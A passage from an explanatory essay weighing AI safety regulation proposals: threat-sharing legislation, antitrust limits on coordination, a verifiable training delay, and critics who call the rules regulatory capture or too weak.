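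A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would let AI companies share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. This would help the companies learn about threats but would not slow development. Miller, a lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing rules leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A waiting period written into law would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement among themselves.

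### Too protective or too weak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Sacks adds that such rules do not suit the many small, specialised models that businesses now build for themselves.

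According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. That answers the objection about cost, but not one raised by Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil. He argues that rules aimed only at frontier companies let the current ones write the terms and keep others from joining them. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Exempting small companies has a drawback too, because safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

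The objection is serious for anyone who treats the companies' statements as evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, because a company would ask for common limits whether it wanted to escape a dangerous race or keep out competitors. The details of a proposal help to distinguish these motives. Audits and paperwork burden small firms most, as Sacks says. A waiting period delays whichever company has just built a stronger model, so it is a poor way for a leader to protect itself. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and rejects any protection from lawsuits, and a company that only wanted to keep out competitors would ask for neither. However, his proposals on chips and distillation would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as make a slowdown safer. The motives are probably mixed, and a rule can benefit the public even if it also benefits Anthropic.

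Other critics think the companies are offering far too little. Mowshowitz accepts that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices, but he considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and thinks racing to superintelligence to set the example is not worth it. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer, and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. According to the Axios article, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models altogether.

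Tech Trenches makes the most practical complaint, that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original date in November and will not see the day training starts. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, but it alone decides what would satisfy it. Globes argues that, across the industry, competition explains why slowing down is hard but does not excuse a company that believes the danger is grave and carries on. It adds that until the companies say which test results would make them postpone a product, it is difficult to know how much weight they give to safety when it conflicts with their business.
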